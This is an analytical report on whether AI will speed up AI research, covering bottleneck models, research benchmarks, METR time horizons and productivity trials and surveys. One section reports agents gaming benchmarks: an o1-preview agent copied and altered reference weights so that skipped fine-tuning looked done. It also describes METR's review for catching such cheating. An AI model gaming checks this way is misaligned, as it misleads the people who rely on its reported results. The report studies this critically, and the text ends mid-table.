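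Today's agents may be limited by their research ability rather than by their chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports that the average review score of papers by OpenAI's Codex fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when the agent worked on the same topics with much faster chips. The paper attributes this to the agent's experiment design. However, the projects were small, and faster chips might have helped an agent that could use them well.

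Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics reply that the same algorithm also makes the company's largest models more capable. Experiments then need more capable models to stay near the frontier, so the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run doesn't increase.

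Forethought cites historical evidence against an elasticity of substitution near zero, which would mean that extra researchers couldn't make up for a shortage of experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms kept improving.

Bigger models may have made new discoveries possible, because small experiments can miss things that only work at scale. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that training on human feedback, which helped turn language models into useful chatbots, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The same interviewee thought researchers could partly avoid this problem by finding the smallest scale at which an experiment is still informative. AI labour would also help small experiments most, because writing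 their code usually costs more than running them.

Forecasting is also harder because some algorithmic gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for the main stage of training cut its compute needs 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In its essay on data, Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms improve only half as fast if training runs stop growing. Forethought says this would halve r, the returns to software research, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Davidson and Houlden had already cut r from 3 to 1.7 to account for this dependence on scale. Their final central estimate was 1.2, so a slightly larger correction would take it below 1.

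### Training runs take months

A new algorithm does little for capabilities until someone trains a model with it, and a leading model takes about three months to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much delay this training time adds once AI does all the research.

In the basic model, which leaves out retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each generation also has to be retrained, the pace can only double if training takes half as long. A company can achieve this by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of to build a smarter model. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive case, where one doubling would have been enough without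 retraining, the company needs two.

A spreadsheet version gives longer delays. It starts with full automation, software doubling about every month and a first training run of 100 days. In one typical setting, capabilities go to infinity, the end point of the model, after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With retraining and a first run of 30 days, this takes 10 months.

The results differ because the simple calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes automation arrives suddenly at a company whose runs still take three months. Retraining is therefore mostly an obstacle to the fastest scenarios, which take only a few months. It matters less if companies see automation coming and shorten their runs beforehand. The simple calculation also assumes that a run needing half the compute can finish in half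 the time, which requires spreading the work across enough chips. If companies can't do that, retraining could cause a much longer delay.

A company can also improve a model it already has by giving it better tools, making it cheaper to run or continuing its training. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible way around the limit, but say it is unclear how much it can achieve.

### Data beyond the human level

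Models learn much of what they know from human writing and expert demonstrations. Forethought expects this to cause two delays once AI passes the best human researchers. Laboratories could no longer improve their data by extracting what people already know, and AI would have to use scarce compute to create better examples than any that exist.

The other delay is a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs. When AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do to master something new. AI could therefore match human researchers at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using the techniques it invents.

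Forethought argues that both problems slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. This holds as long as the percentage stays the same. If it grew with each generation, the effect would be more like diminishing returns, and progress could slow down instead of accelerating.

### Dividing the work among a million copies

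The limits discussed so far are things that researchers need. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the number of researchers is itself a problem. A company can build twice as many cars by doubling everything in its factory, but a research team that does the same work twice still has only one discovery.

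The growth equation partly accounts for diminishing returns to adding researchers through the exponent λ, but it applies the same discount at any size. Going from ten million researchers to twenty million speeds up progress by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would improve software about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that brings in every engineer alive. Its productivity wouldn't double within ten minutes, because someone would have to find, install and test each improvement, and several rounds would have to follow one another.

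He therefore adds another ingredient, which he calls parallelization technology: whatever allows people or machines to split up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include software for managing teams of agents and a simulator that can test many designs at once. At any moment, the scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, determines the pace of research.

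What happens after full automation depends on how fast the technology for organising researchers improves. If it keeps up with the growing fleet, the standard forecasts hold. If it lags behind the fleet but still improves faster than AI software, progress explodes more slowly. If it improves more slowly than AI software, automation might raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Estimates of r don't distinguish between these cases, because they come from a period when researchers were probably scarcer than ways of organising them.

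Copies of a model should be easier to organise than people because they start with identical knowledge, need no onboarding and can share complete records of their work. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. One of Forethought's interviewees was less hopeful and imagined the copies "all having to review each other's pull requests", as engineers do at companies that have grown too large. Running fewer, faster copies would reduce the need for coordination.

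The copies' similarity is also a weakness. The nine copies of Claude converged on a few ideas until people gave them different starting points, and Trammell calls the lack of variety among today's models a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Still, copying lets a company use its best researcher every time instead of working its way down the list of available talent, as it must when hiring. Trammell also thinks that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than a brain.

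This disagreement may be among the easier ones to settle by experiment. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Researchers could see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

### The slow corporation

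All these arguments look for something that would stop a faster workforce from making faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, published in May 2025, asks instead how much a slower workforce would lose. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
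| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | a normal mix | equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a leading company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI copies that think 50 times as fast as people, so each has 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

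SlowCorp seems badly handicapped because its 800 ordinary researchers have only a week to plan, run and interpret experiments on an enormous number of chips. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a speed-up of at least 10, and the essay's best guess is 20. Anyone who expects a much smaller speed-up has to explain why making researchers faster would help so much less than making them slower would hurt.

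The CES formula gives a possible explanation of how a person can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and AutomatedCorp hardly better than normal. Suppose SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its staff, and so 1/250 of its labour. With σ = 1, SlowCorp's output is 16 times lower than NormalCorp's, and multiplying NormalCorp's labour by 250 would raise its output 16-fold. With σ = 0.5, SlowCorp's output is 125 times lower, but multiplying NormalCorp's labour by 250 would only double its output.

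The essay anticipates this objection with the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. It doubts that AI research is in the same position, because the field's compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of people. It also imagines aliens who think 50 times as slowly as humans. They could make the same argument about the limits of faster thinking, and human researchers would prove them wrong.

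The essay lists other asymmetries. Crowding gets worse as a workforce grows, so the essay cuts SlowCorp's staff by only four-fifths while multiplying AutomatedCorp's by 50. A week may be an especially awkward length of time for people because they need days to get started. Losing the few best researchers may hurt SlowCorp more than having thousands of researchers that good helps AutomatedCorp. The essay simply assumes that AutomatedCorp has overcome any lack of variety among its copies.

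Readers who commented on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised stronger objections. One reader argued that the ten-million-fold growth is weak evidence, because the largest models grew along with the chips while the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow. The essay's author replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. Using about 1,000 times less training compute would set the company back a little over four years of normal algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover if it moved many times faster.

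Another commenter thought that SlowCorp does badly mainly because its field's methods were developed under different conditions. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish an ordinary training run in its week. A field that had always had such a ratio would have invented shorter runs and automated more of its testing, so its slow researchers would lose less than the comparison suggests. This implies that AutomatedCorp would also gain less, though the commenter couldn't say how much less.

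A third accepted the argument but favored a tenfold speed-up over a twentyfold one, because large projects are hard to divide and a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The author answered that AutomatedCorp's researchers would still think 50 times as fast, even if crowding were so harmful that having 50 times as many workers was worth only a fivefold increase in speed.

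## Tests of models on research tasks

The size of a fleet matters only if each copy can do research, and benchmarks test part of that ability. A research benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results by a fixed rule. The more informative benchmarks also have human experts attempt the tasks under similar conditions.

### One task from start to score

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, has seven tasks in machine learning research. In one, the agent gets a working script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. The agent has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing the resulting model.

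The environment is a computer with AI chips, the script, written instructions and a scoring program. An agent might start by timing the script and find that the chips spend much of the run waiting for data. It then rewrites the data-loading code, times the script again, and continues making and testing changes until it reaches its time limit. The scoring program then runs the finished script, compares the resulting model with the one from the original script, and records the running time.

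Seconds can't be averaged with the results of the other tasks, some of which measure a model's error. RE-Bench therefore converts every result to a scale on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong solution by the benchmark's designers scores 1. Running times go on a logarithmic scale, so that each halving counts the same:

score = log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / designers' time)

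If the original script takes 300 seconds, the designers' version takes 100 and the agent's takes 150, the agent scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. An agent that beats the designers scores above 1.

For the human comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. That lead is less impressive than it sounds, because people have made little progress after two hours and their scores are still close to zero. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best one, the experts scored twice as high. The agents could try out solutions more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time.

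Those agents are long out of date. RE-Bench's tasks are now part of the larger suite that METR uses to estimate time horizons. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that suite was nearly saturated by March 2026. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that their scores hardly distinguish them.

### Reproducing papers and entering contests

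Other benchmarks cover other parts of a researcher's job. Clark collects the scores of three of them:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | reruns a paper's own code and answers questions about the output | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | enters 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
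| PostTrainBench | trains small open models to do better on set tests | not given | 25–28% (April 2026) |

One of CORE-Bench's creators has declared it solved, but it tests a modest skill. The agent gets a paper's code and data, and has to install the right software, run the code and find the answer in the output. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark from April 2025, is much harder because the agent gets only the paper and has to write the code itself. The best agent at launch earned 21% of the available marks across 20 papers. On three of those papers, doctoral researchers in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, against 27% for OpenAI's o1. The AI scores come from an earlier generation of models. *PAPERBENCHX (2026)* has since extended this kind of test to disciplines beyond machine learning.

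MLE-bench uses contests from the website Kaggle, and its score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal against the human entrants. Scores rose from 16.9% for o1 in a fairly simple scaffold, the program around a model that lets it act, to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in a scaffold that searches through many possible solutions. Part of that rise came from better scaffolds. Each contest also supplies the data and the measure of success, and choosing these is often the hard part of research.

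PostTrainBench compares agents with an unusually tough human standard. Each agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained and has to improve the model's results on tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine. The standard is the version that the model's developers released, which scores 51%. In spring 2026, agents got about half as far as these professional teams, who didn't have the benchmark's time limit. Unlike the other two tests, this one still left agents plenty of room to improve.

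### From success rates to time horizons

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared with each other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which expresses results in hours of human work instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are now estimated.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI agent attempt each task six times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The curve can be written as

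chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a b of 0.85. It has a 64% chance on a one-hour task, 36% on a four-hour task and 24% on an eight-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be only about 23 minutes.

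A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, though a two-hour horizon is commonly misread as an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was unreliable on the rest. The horizon is also measured by how long tasks take people, but it is commonly misread as how long an agent can work by itself. Anthropic writes that METR found its Claude Mythos Preview model "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the 16 hours are the time a person would need for the tasks.

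The series now runs from half a minute to about a week:

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

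The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the figure from a report in The Information, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons become ten times as long each year, compared with a little over three times under the older trend of doubling every seven months.

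### Why long tasks are hard to measure

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than a year of progress at the latest pace. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. Its early 2026 suite had only 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. That left too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate would drop to half, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

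Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one, and many will give up. METR therefore often estimated the human time for the longest tasks instead of measuring it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would barely change, because scaling all the human times equally would scale every model's horizon by the same factor. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

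The known biases push the estimates in different directions. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer, and accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its times are too long for people who know the project, since its contractors see each task for the first time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

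METR has responded by adding tasks. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

More tasks may not solve the problem, because a year-long task may not differ in kind from a week-long one. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. Cotra points out that most large software projects can also be partly divided this way. Debugging one failing test is hard to split up, but a month's work divides fairly well, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always does. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because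 splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if she is even half right about how well large projects divide, going from week-long to year-long tasks is a smaller step for an AI than going from hour-long to week-long ones.

### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic gives each of its models a test much like the fine-tuning task in RE-Bench. The model receives code that trains a small language model on a CPU and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up was 2.9-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5 that November, 30-fold for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview in April.

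All these figures are relative to the unimproved starting code. Anthropic expects a skilled researcher to need four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast, so Mythos Preview's version runs about 13 times as fast as the researcher's would. Anthropic gives no figure for how far the same person would get in a week. The company calls its model superhuman at this part of research, which seems fair if the researcher has a working day but is unproven if they have longer.

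The size of the gain also depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Google's engineers had already heavily tuned Gemini's training before AlphaEvolve was applied to it, and the saving was 1%. A 52-fold speed-up on a practice problem is good evidence that a model can optimise code, but the model is unlikely to speed up a company's real training runs by as much.

### When the score goes up for the wrong reason

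Agents cheat on benchmarks too, as the copies of Claude did in Anthropic's April project. In one attempt at the RE-Bench task described above, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview made its script very fast by skipping the fine-tuning. It copied the reference model's weights and altered some of them, so that the result looked fine-tuned.

METR looks for cheating in every evaluation. Software searches the run records for suspicious steps, several people review whatever it flags, and they rescore the run if the agent cheated. These checks are part of why an evaluation that could in theory take one day takes a week or two. They also mean that a published horizon depends on human decisions about what counts as cheating. Benchmarks run without such a review tend to produce scores that are too high, and the problem gets worse as models get better at finding loopholes. Clark adds that training can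 teach models to cheat by rewarding them for cheating on badly built practice tasks.

Very high scores can also be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs on which the best model scored about 2% in late 2023. But most benchmarks contain some faulty questions, so past a certain point a higher score may only mean that a model has reproduced more of the benchmark's mistakes. Clark's example of a benchmark with such faults is ImageNet, a standard image collection in which about 6% of the labels in one part are wrong or ambiguous.

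### Tests of judgement

All of these tests fix the goal in advance. Research taste is much harder to test, and Anthropic tried to do so using records of its own staff at work.

Researchers at Anthropic had been using Claude for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In sessions between January and March 2026, the company found 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

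Anthropic chose only moments when the person had made a poor choice, so neither figure shows that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The company itself says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and 51% is a rather low score on such moments. The comparison between models is more useful. With 129 moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The judge was also a Claude model and may be biased towards the way other Claude models reason. No one carried out the suggested steps, so it is unknown whether they would have produced useful results.

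METR's November update includes a test closer to real research, in which models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the bar is somewhat lower than practical usefulness. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

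Models are improving at judgement too, from a much lower level, but there is no trend line for it like the one for software. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to stay hard to establish. This is partly because it is expensive to have an expert read every answer, and because experts disagree. Two other recent benchmarks take a similar approach. *ARE-bench (2026)* draws its tasks from real researchers' sessions and workspaces, and *Into the Unknown (2026)* uses open scientific problems, which have no answer key.

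The unevenness may arise because companies have trained their models hardest on tasks whose answers a program can check, where reinforcement learning works best. These tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

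### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite end. METR compares them to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in the stated time, not someone who knows the project well. In earlier work, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people grade the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. A benchmark score therefore shows what a model can do when someone else has specified the problem well, and everyday performance is usually lower.

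In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that score highest on its composite index of capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google to calculate their 80% horizons, the length of tasks they complete with 80% success. It calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. This would mean that the horizons on real work were only around 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

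The gap is real, but those ratios depend heavily on assumptions. Naam didn't have METR measurements for all the models, so he converted their scores on the composite index into horizons. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the criticisms of his argument. The model in the earlier example has an 80% horizon of 23 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would fall to under 5 minutes. If 19% were impossible, its horizon would fall to about 40 seconds, a 34-fold drop with no change in the model's ability. Real requests from busy colleagues surely include some impossible tasks, while benchmark designers take care to remove such tasks from their tests.

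Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how much faster AI progress has become. Anthropic makes this point about public benchmarks, and it also applies to the company's own speed test. By Amdahl's law, even a 52-fold speed-up does little to speed up research overall if optimising training code takes up only a small part of a research team's time.

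## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds people up

A benchmark measures a model working alone. To measure how much AI speeds people up, researchers can run a trial in which people do some tasks with AI and some without, or they can ask people how much AI helps them. METR did both with the same programmers in 2025. The programmers said AI had sped them up, but the trial found that it had slowed them down.

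### A measured slowdown and a believed speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of sixteen programmers, all regular contributors to large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each programmer listed real bugs and features they planned to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

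Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

Earlier experiments found that AI made programmers much faster, but those experiments used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. Other studies counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can inflate by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. In METR's trial, the programmers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so longer code or split jobs could not affect the result.

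The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The estimate is also rough because so few people took part, and its confidence interval runs from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer. The models tested are now several generations old, so the slowdown no longer describes current models.

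The gap between what these programmers believed and what was measured is still useful for judging surveys. They thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. They were actually about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They had just done the tasks themselves, some with AI and some without, a comparison most survey respondents haven't made.

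### The tasks that programmers kept back

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers had submitted more than 800 tasks by February 2026, when METR (2026) published the results. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The data suggest a speed-up but are also consistent with no effect.

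METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them "20 hours" without it.

A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it helps with most. In a made-up example, a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All nine take 36 hours without AI and 16.4 with it, a saving of 54%. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

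The bias is probably smaller than that, since METR believes only a minority of people and tasks dropped out. But the missing people include the heaviest users of AI, who are the most relevant for a laboratory that wants to automate its research. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to let a coin flip decide whether they could use AI. METR concludes from conversations with the programmers that AI was probably speeding them up more than in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence about how much.

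### More code than finished work

Field studies follow people who choose their own tools, rather than assigning tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The study counted *pull requests*, which are packages of proposed code changes that colleagues review before they join the shared code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month before the announcement and 44.3 a month by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

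Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues had records for 802 developers who started using AI at different times. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew with continued use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that with these methods, gains from growing AI use are wrongly counted as general changes over time.

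The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Splitting work into pieces would have made pull requests smaller, but the median one grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share that colleagues later reversed stayed flat. The increase did strain review, because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose to 84%. The study did not measure the value of the extra code.

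Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and looked further down the line, to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing code and releasing a product:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations of AI tools (1 = before) |
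|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People still have to review AI-written code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. In the CES formula with equal weights, unlimited output from one stage would raise the final product by at most 26%. Releases have risen by slightly more, which is possible because the newer agents also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing, but use of new apps had not risen, either because the added apps were poor or because users hadn't found them yet.

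An AI laboratory has a similar chain, from code to experiments to results to a better model, so counting lines or pull requests will probably exaggerate how much research has sped up. Unlike a software company, the laboratory can use a better training method without waiting for customers to discover it, and it can quickly check whether new code is any good by running experiments. But every new experiment needs chips, a bottleneck that most software companies don't have. Human attention is scarce in both places. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

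The only large trial with researchers as subjects fits the same pattern. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its coding agent to randomly chosen social scientists who work with data. Over six months they started 14% more projects than a control group, but did not submit or post significantly more papers, and the quality of their work was no higher. A social science paper can easily take longer than six months, so some of the extra projects may still turn into papers. Of the 1,208 recruits, 248 already used coding agents and were followed separately, so the comparison leaves out the keenest users, much as in METR's second trial.

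### What researchers expected in 2024

Asking people is cheaper than running a trial and can cover work that no trial has studied. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) of Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers from companies, non-profits and universities open-ended questions about what their work consisted of, how much of it AI would automate in the next five years, and what would change if AI could do two sample tasks.

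One of the tasks was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant, then fine-tune the model and test it. A researcher who had spent at least a month on this kind of work said an AI that could do it would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight researchers thought AI able to do the sample tasks would take over a substantial share of their working hours, but six also doubted that such AI would arrive soon.

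Their forecasts for the next five years varied just as much. Two expected agents to write the code and run experiments from a plain-English description, which is roughly what coding agents do now. Two expected little effect on research, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight agreed that engineering would be the first part of research to change. The researchers Forethought interviewed that spring imagined a finished fleet, but these eight were describing their own next few years, so their answers can already be checked against what happened, and the optimists were closer.

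### Speed is not value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about speed and value separately, because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little value to the project.

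In one of METR's examples, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't speed up. The same work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so this person can honestly report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worthless, the week produced less value than a week without AI would have.

METR asked about value in three ways:

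- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people "just like you", but without access to AI, how many would it need to hire?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The three medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, and the median for speed was 3 times. Answers to the second question should have been somewhat higher than answers to the first, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one, so replacing a worker who is twice as fast should take more than two copies. They weren't clearly higher, which suggests that many respondents gave a general impression instead of working through each question.

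Respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The first of those dates falls in the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the discrepancy is some reason to doubt the respondents' estimates.

Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It thinks one of the seven did have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Their estimates could be accurate or an overcorrection.

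The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the topic. METR still considers averages this high plausible. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which at least shows that respondents took their answers seriously.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its own employees several times. In 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about their daily use of Claude, recruiting them through internal channels and direct messages. The published questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with questions people can answer roughly from memory. Respondents were asked to estimate "what percentage of your work involved Claude/other AI tools" twelve months earlier, choosing from five ranges from "0–20%" to "80–100%".

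Later surveys went with particular models, and the reported gains rose quickly:

| Date or model | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | fewer than 20 heavy users | median 2 times, mean above 3 |
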